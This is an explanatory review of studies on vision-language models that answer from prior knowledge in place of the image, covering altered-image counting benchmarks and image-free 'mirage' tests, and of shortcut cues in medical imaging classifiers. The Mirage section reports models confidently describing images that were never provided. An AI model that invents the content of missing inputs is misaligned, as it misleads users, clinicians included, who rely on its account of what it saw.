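In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built a test called VLMBias from images of familiar things with one detail changed. They had image generators add a leg to 91 kinds of animal and alter the logos on cars and shoes. They used programs to draw altered flags, chess positions and game boards, as well as optical illusions and patterned grids with one odd cell. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

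All five models answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures in VLMBias, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and about 76% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. Accuracy was 2.1% on questions about animals' legs and 2.3% on questions about the rows and columns of game boards.

The 17.05% is an average over seven tasks, not all of which involve counting. One consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, half of them in their original form. The models scored 50.9% on that task, about the same as guessing, and averaged 11.4% on the other six.

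Some of the counting is also hard. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on VLMBias. Models may therefore score low on the boards partly because they can't count that many lines accurately. Errors in counting legs are better evidence of a shortcut because there are at most five legs to count.

The patterned grids show that a model can make the same kind of mistake without any knowledge of the subject. In these grids, the number of circles or tally marks per cell rises steadily towards the centre, except in one cell. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, so no model could have memorized them, but 56% of the wrong answers about the odd cell gave the number that would fit the surrounding pattern.

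The models also did badly on yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", averaging 100% on the original pictures but 25.1% on the altered ones. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the right answer was always "yes" for an original picture and "no" for an altered one. A model that always says "yes" would score 100% and 0%, and earlier research has found that VLMs lean towards "yes".

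Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%. The share of prior answers fell by about 41 points, so roughly half of the prior answers that disappeared were replaced by other wrong answers. Recognizing the subject evidently encouraged the prior answer, but the models also had trouble counting. For flags and boards, "removing the background" sometimes meant redrawing the picture so that it no longer resembled the original.

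Vo and colleagues also tested whether the image encoder loses information about the extra leg before the language part of a model can use it. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy. The full model scored 49.7% on the same images and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

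This suggests that the encoder captured the extra leg but the language part did not use that information. However, a generator made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of counting legs. The full model was also weak at counting when prior knowledge did not suggest an answer, scoring only 65.5% at telling four plain rectangles from five.

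### An easier counting test

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tried to make counting easy, so that errors would be better evidence that a model was relying on prior knowledge. They used Google's image generator Nano Banana to make 554 counterfactual pairs. Each pair has an ordinary image and a copy with a different number of one part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Most of the numbers are small.

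They tested 16 models with thinking mode switched off, so the models did not write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were closed models. The other 14 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and included versions of Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 with up to about 32 billion parameters. None of the studies discussed here tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public models of late 2026, so the findings may not hold for those models.

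| | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Not stated here | 64.6% |

The models chose from four options, one of which was the prior answer. On altered images, they picked the prior answer 39.1% of the time and another wrong answer 11.4% of the time, so 77% of their errors were the prior answer. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, that share would have been about 33%. When the models wrote their own answers instead, their average accuracy on altered images was 46.8%, and about 74% of their errors were the prior answer.

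Accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted accuracy on altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images but 17 points below Gemma 4 31B on the altered ones.

The human figures are higher than any one person's score would be because they come from majority votes. Twenty-five people saw each image for a few seconds. If each person independently had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The figures show that the images are clear enough for a group to agree on the answer, but they are not directly comparable with a model's single answer to each image.

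Some of the errors are probably capability failures. On altered images, accuracy was 69% when the right answer was two, but only 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary images showed no such decline, because models can answer correctly from prior knowledge however many parts there are.

Models also gave the prior answer far more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of the time) than when one was added (22% to 36%). Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. Another possible reason is that an animal with three visible legs may have a fourth hidden behind them, so "four" is a more reasonable answer for a missing leg than for an added one.

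### Attempts to reduce prior answers

Naming the subject in the question was not the main cause of these errors. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names with general words, such as "animal" for "parrot", accuracy hardly changed, so the models must have recognized the parrot from the picture. The researchers then tried four ways to make the models rely more on what the picture shows. The table gives the average change on altered images, in percentage points.

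| Change | Models | Accuracy | Prior answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | All 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some images are altered | All 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Switch on thinking mode | Qwen3.5 4B and 27B, Gemma 4 E2B and 31B | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increase attention to the parts to be counted | The 14 open-weight models | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to the answer. The researchers tried 12 settings of the attention change on each model and kept the best, so the resulting gain is an optimistic estimate.

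All four gains are small. Even when warned that counts might be unrealistic and told to "count only what you actually see", the models averaged only 53.8%. Vo and colleagues found similarly small gains with older models. Telling the models to rely only on the image raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and telling them to check their answers raised it by 2.7.

Blurring helped much less than removing the background did in VLMBias. One likely reason is that the parts to be counted stayed sharp, so a model could still recognize a bird from its legs. The models and tasks also differ, so the two gains do not measure the same effect.

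The evidence on whether thinking helps is mixed. On part of VLMBias, the accuracy of o3, o4-mini and Grok 4 rose with the length of their reasoning to about 40% and then declined. Vo and colleagues conclude that too much thinking lowers accuracy, but models may simply reason for longer about harder images. Switching thinking on and off for the same images, as in CounterCount, avoids this problem. In another test, o4-mini was given software tools to crop and enlarge the images. It used them on only about 30% of the questions, and its overall accuracy rose from 23.2% to 25.1%.

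### Worked examples as a test of ability

A model that answers "two" for a three-legged peacock may be unable to count the legs, or it may be able to but give the prior answer anyway. The Princeton study separates these cases by putting examples in the prompt, each with an image, a question and the right answer. The examples do not change the model's weights, and 16 of them are unlikely to teach it to count. If accuracy on conflict images rises sharply, the model could probably count already.

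The study used 650 ordinary images and 510 conflict images across five tasks. The examples covered the possible answers as evenly as they could, so a model could not gain by learning that one answer was common. With 16 examples and thinking off, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on conflict images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on conflict images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The table breaks down the changes for the largest model.

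| Task | Conflict images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Number of an animal's legs | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour of an animal | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of a traffic sign | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction an object faces | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position of one object relative to another | +12.3 | +2.9 |

The five gains on conflict images average only about 23 points, with or without weighting by number of images, so the exact size of the overall gain is uncertain. But the contrast between conflict and ordinary images is clear in every task.

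The loss on ordinary counting images also fits the explanation. Suppose a model always gives the prior answer and scores 100% on ordinary images and 0% on conflict images. If it switches to the intended cue and counts correctly 85% of the time, it will score 85% on both, so its score on ordinary images will fall.

Qwen3-VL 32B scored 32.1% on counting without examples and 54.4% with 16. When blank images replaced the pictures in the examples, it scored 28.4%, so learning the answer format cannot explain the improvement. Examples of counting plain shapes, which gave no hint that the animals might be unusual, raised its score to 43.5%, about half the full gain.

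The researchers also blocked the parts of the model's internal image data that represented the animal's identity, such as "peacock". When the model was given no examples, this raised counting accuracy from 32.1% to 46.3%, while blocking the same amount of other image data lowered it to 28.2%. This supports the idea that recognizing the animal triggers the prior answer.

### Why the ordinary images were regenerated

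The researchers made the conflict images with Google's Gemini and also used it to generate or reproduce the ordinary images, so that the difference in scores would not be due to only the conflict images looking generated.

The worked examples make this precaution more important. If only the conflict images looked generated, a model could learn from the examples to avoid the usual answer whenever an image looked generated. It would then improve on conflict images through a new shortcut. Regenerating the ordinary images makes this shortcut much harder to learn, although some conflict images were edited an extra time and may still carry traces of that editing.

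### Where worked examples fail as a test

The direction result is the hardest to interpret because the object faces up or down in every conflict image, but front, back, left or right in every ordinary image. The examples may have helped by showing that "up" and "down" were likely answers. The researchers acknowledge that this task cannot separate the effect of rare directions from that of what people know about particular objects.

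Worked examples can also clear up confusion about the task. With them, Qwen3.5 27B rose from 44.1% to 74.5% overall, the largest gain among five models of roughly 30 billion parameters. Much of that gain came from direction, where it improved by 44.5 points. But it also rose from 15.0% to 99.9% on simple drawings of arrow-like objects, which have no prior answer, so its gain on direction probably has little to do with overcoming a prior answer.

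The examples helped less when the animal had four or five legs. They also did not reliably help with counting 8 to 16 plain shapes, and accuracy fell for some numbers. The results on shapes fit a capability failure, since no prior answer was involved.

A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because a model may be unable to learn from the examples. When given 32 examples with simple pictures and shuffled answers, Qwen3-VL 235B fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, but the 2B version stayed at about 64%. The small model was evidently making little use of the answers in the examples, so its failure to improve would be weak evidence about its visual ability.

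Vo and colleagues found that examples of animals with abnormal legs did not help o4-mini, and some of its replies expressed doubt about whether the example answers were right. The Princeton researchers attribute this to too few examples with too little variety in the answers. That is plausible, but thinking may also matter, since o4-mini is a thinking model and the main Princeton results come from models with thinking switched off. Running the Princeton examples on o4-mini would help show which explanation is right.

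### Scores without any image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models 200 questions that refer to an image, such as a request to read a number plate, without attaching the image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related versions confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 identified a nonexistent tissue slide as kidney, and Sonnet 4.5 identified one as heart muscle.

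They then removed the images from six established benchmarks, three medical and three general, two of which use video. For each model and benchmark they calculated what they call the mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

On average, the four models tested (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The researchers used each model's thinking mode where they could. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

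The formula doesn't account for lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, has only yes-or-no questions in the version used. If a model scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them, it would get about 50% without them, giving a ratio of 67%. A fairer formula subtracts the expected accuracy of random guessing from both scores. The table gives the corrected ratios for GPT-5.1, assuming four options per question in MMMU-Pro and five in the other two benchmarks.

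| Benchmark | Without images | With images | Ratio | Ratio after subtracting guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |

The corrected ratios are still high, particularly for MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images was always larger than the further gain from adding them, but counts elsewhere in their paper imply that Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, less than the 36.7 points it gained with them. The counts may come from a separate run.

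Telling a model that the image is missing can hide some of its ability to answer without one. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks in the table when the prompt said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. Benchmark makers often use such a prompt to find questions that need no image, so they may miss some. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it assumes an image is there, but the extra instruction could also lower accuracy for other reasons.

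### A text-only model on a chest X-ray benchmark

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about chest X-rays from text alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot take images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the benchmark's held-out test questions, the model outscored every leading VLM in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

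The model had an advantage because it was trained on questions from the same source as the test. The comparison shows that patterns in the questions and answer options give away many of the answers. Relying on these patterns is a shortcut that also works on the held-out questions, so the result doesn't show that the model has more knowledge of X-rays than the VLMs or the radiologists.

### Removing questions that need no image

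Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for repairing benchmarks. They first test all the models being compared without images and remove every question that at least one model answers correctly. They then compare the models with images on the remaining questions. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA.

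Many of the removed questions may have needed their images. If every question needed its image and three models guessed independently among five options, at least one model would be right on $1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%$ of the questions, and B-Clean would remove all of those. With four options, it would remove 58%. Running each model several times and removing only the questions that it answers correctly more often than chance would discard fewer of these questions.

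The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because all three models got them wrong without images. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A likely explanation is that the wording of these questions favours a wrong answer. As with ImageNet-A, this score does not measure how often a model fails in general. Asadi and colleagues say that scores on the cleaned questions are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

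The ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but in both cases the two models that swapped places ended up within about two points of each other, which is a small gap for a test of roughly 400 to 500 questions. The change is clearer on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.1 lost its 8-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What a high ratio says about the model

A high ratio is evidence against the benchmark, because a model could earn much of its score without images, but it does not show that the model ignores images when it has them. For example, a benchmark might ask how many legs ordinary animals have. One model counts the legs when there is a picture and otherwise gives the usual number for that animal. Another always gives the usual number. If the first counts without mistakes, both score 100% with and without images, so both have a ratio of 100%. A picture of a five-legged cow would distinguish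 them, because only the first would answer five.

Asadi and colleagues also state that they do not claim models never use images. Accuracy in their tests rose when the images were present, which shows that the models use them at least some of the time.

A low ratio doesn't prove that a model uses the right part of the image, either, because removing the whole image can't reveal a shortcut within it. A model that refuses to answer without an image has a ratio of zero, but it may still identify cows by the grass when given one.

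In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL 32B, for signs that they answer as if the image were missing even when it is there. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model responded that it could not answer or was unsure. They then trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the internal activity.

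To keep the classifiers from relying on a question's topic, the study paired rewordings of the same question about the same image that had led to different labels. On VQA-RAD, a classifier given the model's internal activity from the run with the image was right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen (guessing would give 50%). A classifier given only the text of the responses was right 62% and 59% of the time. The models' internal activity therefore contains some information about the label that the text classifier missed.

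Classifiers given the difference between the model's activity with and without the image did much better, with accuracies of 97% and 96%. But the label depends on the model's response without the image, and its activity in that run will reflect whether it is answering or declining. Much of this accuracy may therefore come from how the researchers defined the labels.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that two different processes produce these answers. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms an internal representation of things that are not in the image and answers from that. As part of their evidence, they measured how much the question text raises the probability that Ovis gives to the right answer:

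$$\mathrm{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

Here $a^*$ is the right answer, $Q$ is the question and $Q_\emptyset$ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?". The average was 1.20 for MMMU-Pro, which means the text roughly tripled the probability of the right answer if the logarithm is natural. It was −0.41 for VQA-RAD, where the text made the right answer less likely. The researchers therefore suspect that the mirage-like answers on VQA-RAD came from imagined visual content.

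They call this a hypothesis and note that their evidence is correlational. The labels also have the same weakness as the ratio, because a model that says "four legs" with and without a picture of an ordinary cow may still have counted the legs when it had the picture. Repeating the experiment with conflict images would give better labels, since a model that still gave the prior answer would clearly not be basing it on the part of the picture that matters.

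## Shortcuts found in medical imaging systems

Medical images contain many cues that are not signs of disease. Technicians place metal letters in the frame of an X-ray to mark left and right, surgeons draw on the skin around a mole, and staff use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. A model can learn to associate any of these with a diagnosis. The intended cue is a visible sign of disease, such as a cloudy patch in a lung.

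### Testing at another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a research model, a convolutional network, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the images from Mount Sinai, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

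They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows results for a network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH, mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
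| Indiana | 0.815 |

The score on mixed images is much higher than the score at either hospital because the network could gain by recognizing the hospital. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the mixed test came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the others. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ignores the lungs, therefore has an AUC of about

$$\frac{1 + 0.92 - 0.20}{2} = 0.86.$$

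Zech and colleagues combined chest X-rays from two hospital systems and found that predicting pneumonia from the hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital system was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each.

The network ranked patients in Indiana at least as well as it ranked patients within Mount Sinai or within the NIH, so most of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana comes from the 0.931 being inflated. The Indiana score is also imprecise, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

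A controlled experiment gives better evidence of the shortcut. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on mixed images from both and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixed images but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The network relied more on the hospital when it was a better predictor of pneumonia.

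Scores can change at a new hospital for other reasons too. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The Mount Sinai labels also counted a case as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues note that a model can even score higher elsewhere, for instance if a doctor picked clear examples for the new test.

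DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, checked some of these other explanations. They built research models using the methods of published COVID-19 detectors. The positive training images were 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources separated positive from negative images perfectly.

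The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Using simpler networks did not reduce this drop. Some Spanish patients had tested positive for COVID-19 without visible signs in their lungs, but the drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Shortcuts are therefore the most likely explanation.

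They also warn that a good score at a new hospital does not rule out shortcuts. Networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from another source. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both the training images and the new ones, a model can rely on it and still score well.

### Heat maps and swapped markers

DeGrave and colleagues also made heat maps of the image regions that influenced their models' answers. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, image edges and the outline of the heart.

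Such a map shows where a network found information but not what the information was. Zech and colleagues divided the network's view of each X-ray into 49 regions and found that, on average, the network could identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of them. A lung may therefore be highlighted because of disease or because of a trace left by the hospital's equipment, like the camera traces in ordinary photographs. The regions are also not fully separate, since each one in the network's last layers carries information from its surroundings.

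DeGrave and colleagues tested the suspected cues by changing them in the images. Adding a marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and adding one typical of the negative images lowered them. Both effects were larger than those of swapping random patches of the same size. Random patches are an imperfect control because they rarely contain bright lettering, but a general disturbance would not explain why the two markers had opposite effects. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the models used the patient's position.

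DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, the markers and the borders, so the training images did contain real signs of disease that a model could learn. The COVID-19 models usually changed their answers on the altered images, but this does not show which alteration caused the change. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They did not measure this share directly, but inferred it from the drop in performance and from the shortcuts that could explain some of the performance that remained.

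### Ink around skin lesions

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a commercial network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 close-up images of skin growths. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet surgical ink on the skin, and also cropped the images to remove the ink.

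| Images | Melanomas detected | Benign moles wrongly called melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 |

The same moles appear with and without ink, so the images are close to counterfactual pairs and give strong evidence that the ink caused the false alarms. The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than the images that never had ink, so cropping does more than remove ink. Other features of the surrounding skin, or the larger size of the mole in the frame, may also have affected the answers.

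The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, although false alarms more than tripled. Ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, so it changed their ranking much less than it changed the number that scored above the product's threshold. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been common in the melanoma images used for training, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

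### Covering or erasing the disease

Covering part of an image tests whether a model relies on that part. In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) ran this test on eight VLMs that write reports on chest X-rays. They used two collections in which boxes mark the diseased regions, covered those regions and compared the new reports with the original reports.

In a direct shortcut, a model still reports a finding after the region showing it is covered. In a contextual shortcut, a model stops reporting a finding when a different disease is covered, even though the finding itself is still visible. The rates of both varied greatly between models and collections. The models that wrote the best reports did not always rely most on the right regions.

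Neither pattern proves that a model used a shortcut. Signs of a disease can extend beyond its box, and covering part of an X-ray makes it look unlike anything in training. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the cover itself by also covering an equal area elsewhere, usually the mirror position on the other side of the chest. The table shows how many correct answers changed for the four systems that clearly used the image.

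| System | Diseased region covered | Equal region covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% |

The image-only classifier is not given the question, so its answers must come from the X-ray, and a failure to use images cannot explain its low figure. It was the most accurate of the four on questions about whether a finding was present. It may use cues outside the box, or enough of the disease may remain visible. In 176 of the 452 cases, the radiologists had marked more than one region for the finding and the cover hid only one. In the cases with just one region, the four figures were still low, ranging from 7.4% to 37.6%.

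Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced each X-ray with another patient's that had the opposite label. The four systems kept about half of the answers they had originally gotten right, even though those answers were now wrong. Another system, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question. A language model given only the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the multimodal systems. On 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%, so some of the systems' errors are probably capability failures.

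Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used software to fill in the diseased area with plausible tissue instead of covering it. As a control, they made the same edit elsewhere and left the disease intact. Their main measure is

$$\mathrm{ESG} = P(\text{"absent"} \mid \text{disease erased}) - P(\text{"absent"} \mid \text{control edit}),$$

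where a request to refer the case also counts as "absent". A model that says "absent" whenever it detects an edit scores zero, as does one that always gives the same answer.

One study tested nine commercial VLMs on colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT images. The models were correct on 82.9% to 88.8% of the original images with disease, but still reported the disease in 41.1% to 61.6% of the images from which it had been erased. Their ESG ranged from 0.269 to 0.470. They reported disease in only 9.0% to 30.9% of ordinary disease-free images, so the erased images still contained cues to the disease, such as the surroundings or traces left by an incomplete edit. Incomplete edits are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models still reported the disease 43.3% of the time on the 20 of 36 erasures that specialists accepted.

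Gurram and colleagues then trained a small model on edited images of this kind. It reported only 9.6% of the erased findings and still recognized 84.9% of the intact ones. But they also tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair from the same patient with and without a polyp, and it responded to the real differences no better than the model they had started from.

Written information can also reduce a model's use of the image. *ModaLens* (2026) replaced patients' images with images from other studies. The swap changed 20.94% of a model's answers when the model had only the image and question, but only 4.26% when it also had the radiology report. Using an accurate report is sensible, but a model that does so provides little independent check on the report.

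### Comparing groups of patients

Researchers can also split test results by patient group or equipment. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, covering the diseased region changed 72.1% of Gemma 4's correct answers when the X-ray beam had entered from the back, but 21.0% when it had entered from the front. The beam's direction may not be the cause of this gap, because the mix of diseases also differed between the groups and the comparison did not adjust for it.

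Comparing groups of images from one hospital can reveal shortcuts. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. The departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital could use the machine as a cue for pneumonia.

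### How common are such shortcuts?

These studies do not show how many medical systems rely on shortcuts. Researchers tend to investigate systems they suspect, and a clear failure is easier to publish than a check that finds no problem. DeGrave and colleagues studied training data close to the worst case, and the skin-marking study tested one product on 130 moles. Still, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models.

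Some checks have found no shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to detect specific differences between COVID-19-positive and negative X-rays, such as sharpness and contrast. Both differences were present in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This is good evidence that careful collection helps, but only for the cues the networks were designed to detect. One of the three collections came from BIMCV, which was also the source of the Spanish positive images in the study by DeGrave and colleagues. Models in that study learned shortcuts when those images were combined with negatives from another collection.

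### When a correlated cue is legitimate

Some cues carry diagnostic information even though they are unrelated to how a disease looks. Pneumonia was more common on Mount Sinai's wards than in its emergency department, so a doctor who knew only a patient's department would be right to estimate a higher risk for a ward patient. A model could reasonably do the same if its task were to estimate risk and the difference between departments still existed where the model was used.

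The same information can mislead if the model is supposed to report only what the X-ray shows. Suppose a typical patient's odds of pneumonia are 1 to 2, being on a ward doubles them, and a shadow in the lung triples them. The combined odds are 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. If the model's estimate already includes the ward and the doctor adjusts for it again, the odds become 6 to 1, or 86%. Surgical ink can cause similar double counting. A doctor may mark a mole because it looks suspicious, then treat the model's output as independent evidence even though it is partly based on the ink.

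The hospital an image came from can predict its label, but this doesn't help doctors distinguish between patients at the same hospital. Every patient at Mount Sinai, for example, shares the same hospital cue, whether or not they have pneumonia. Part of the difference between hospitals also came from how they labelled the images.

A chest drain is a more dangerous cue because doctors usually insert it after the diagnosis, to treat a collapsed lung. Zech and colleagues note that drains are common in NIH images labelled with that condition. If 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, a model that relies only on drains will detect 80% of the cases but miss all 20 untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Measuring accuracy on untreated patients alone would reveal the problem, but testing at another hospital may not, because doctors there use drains too.
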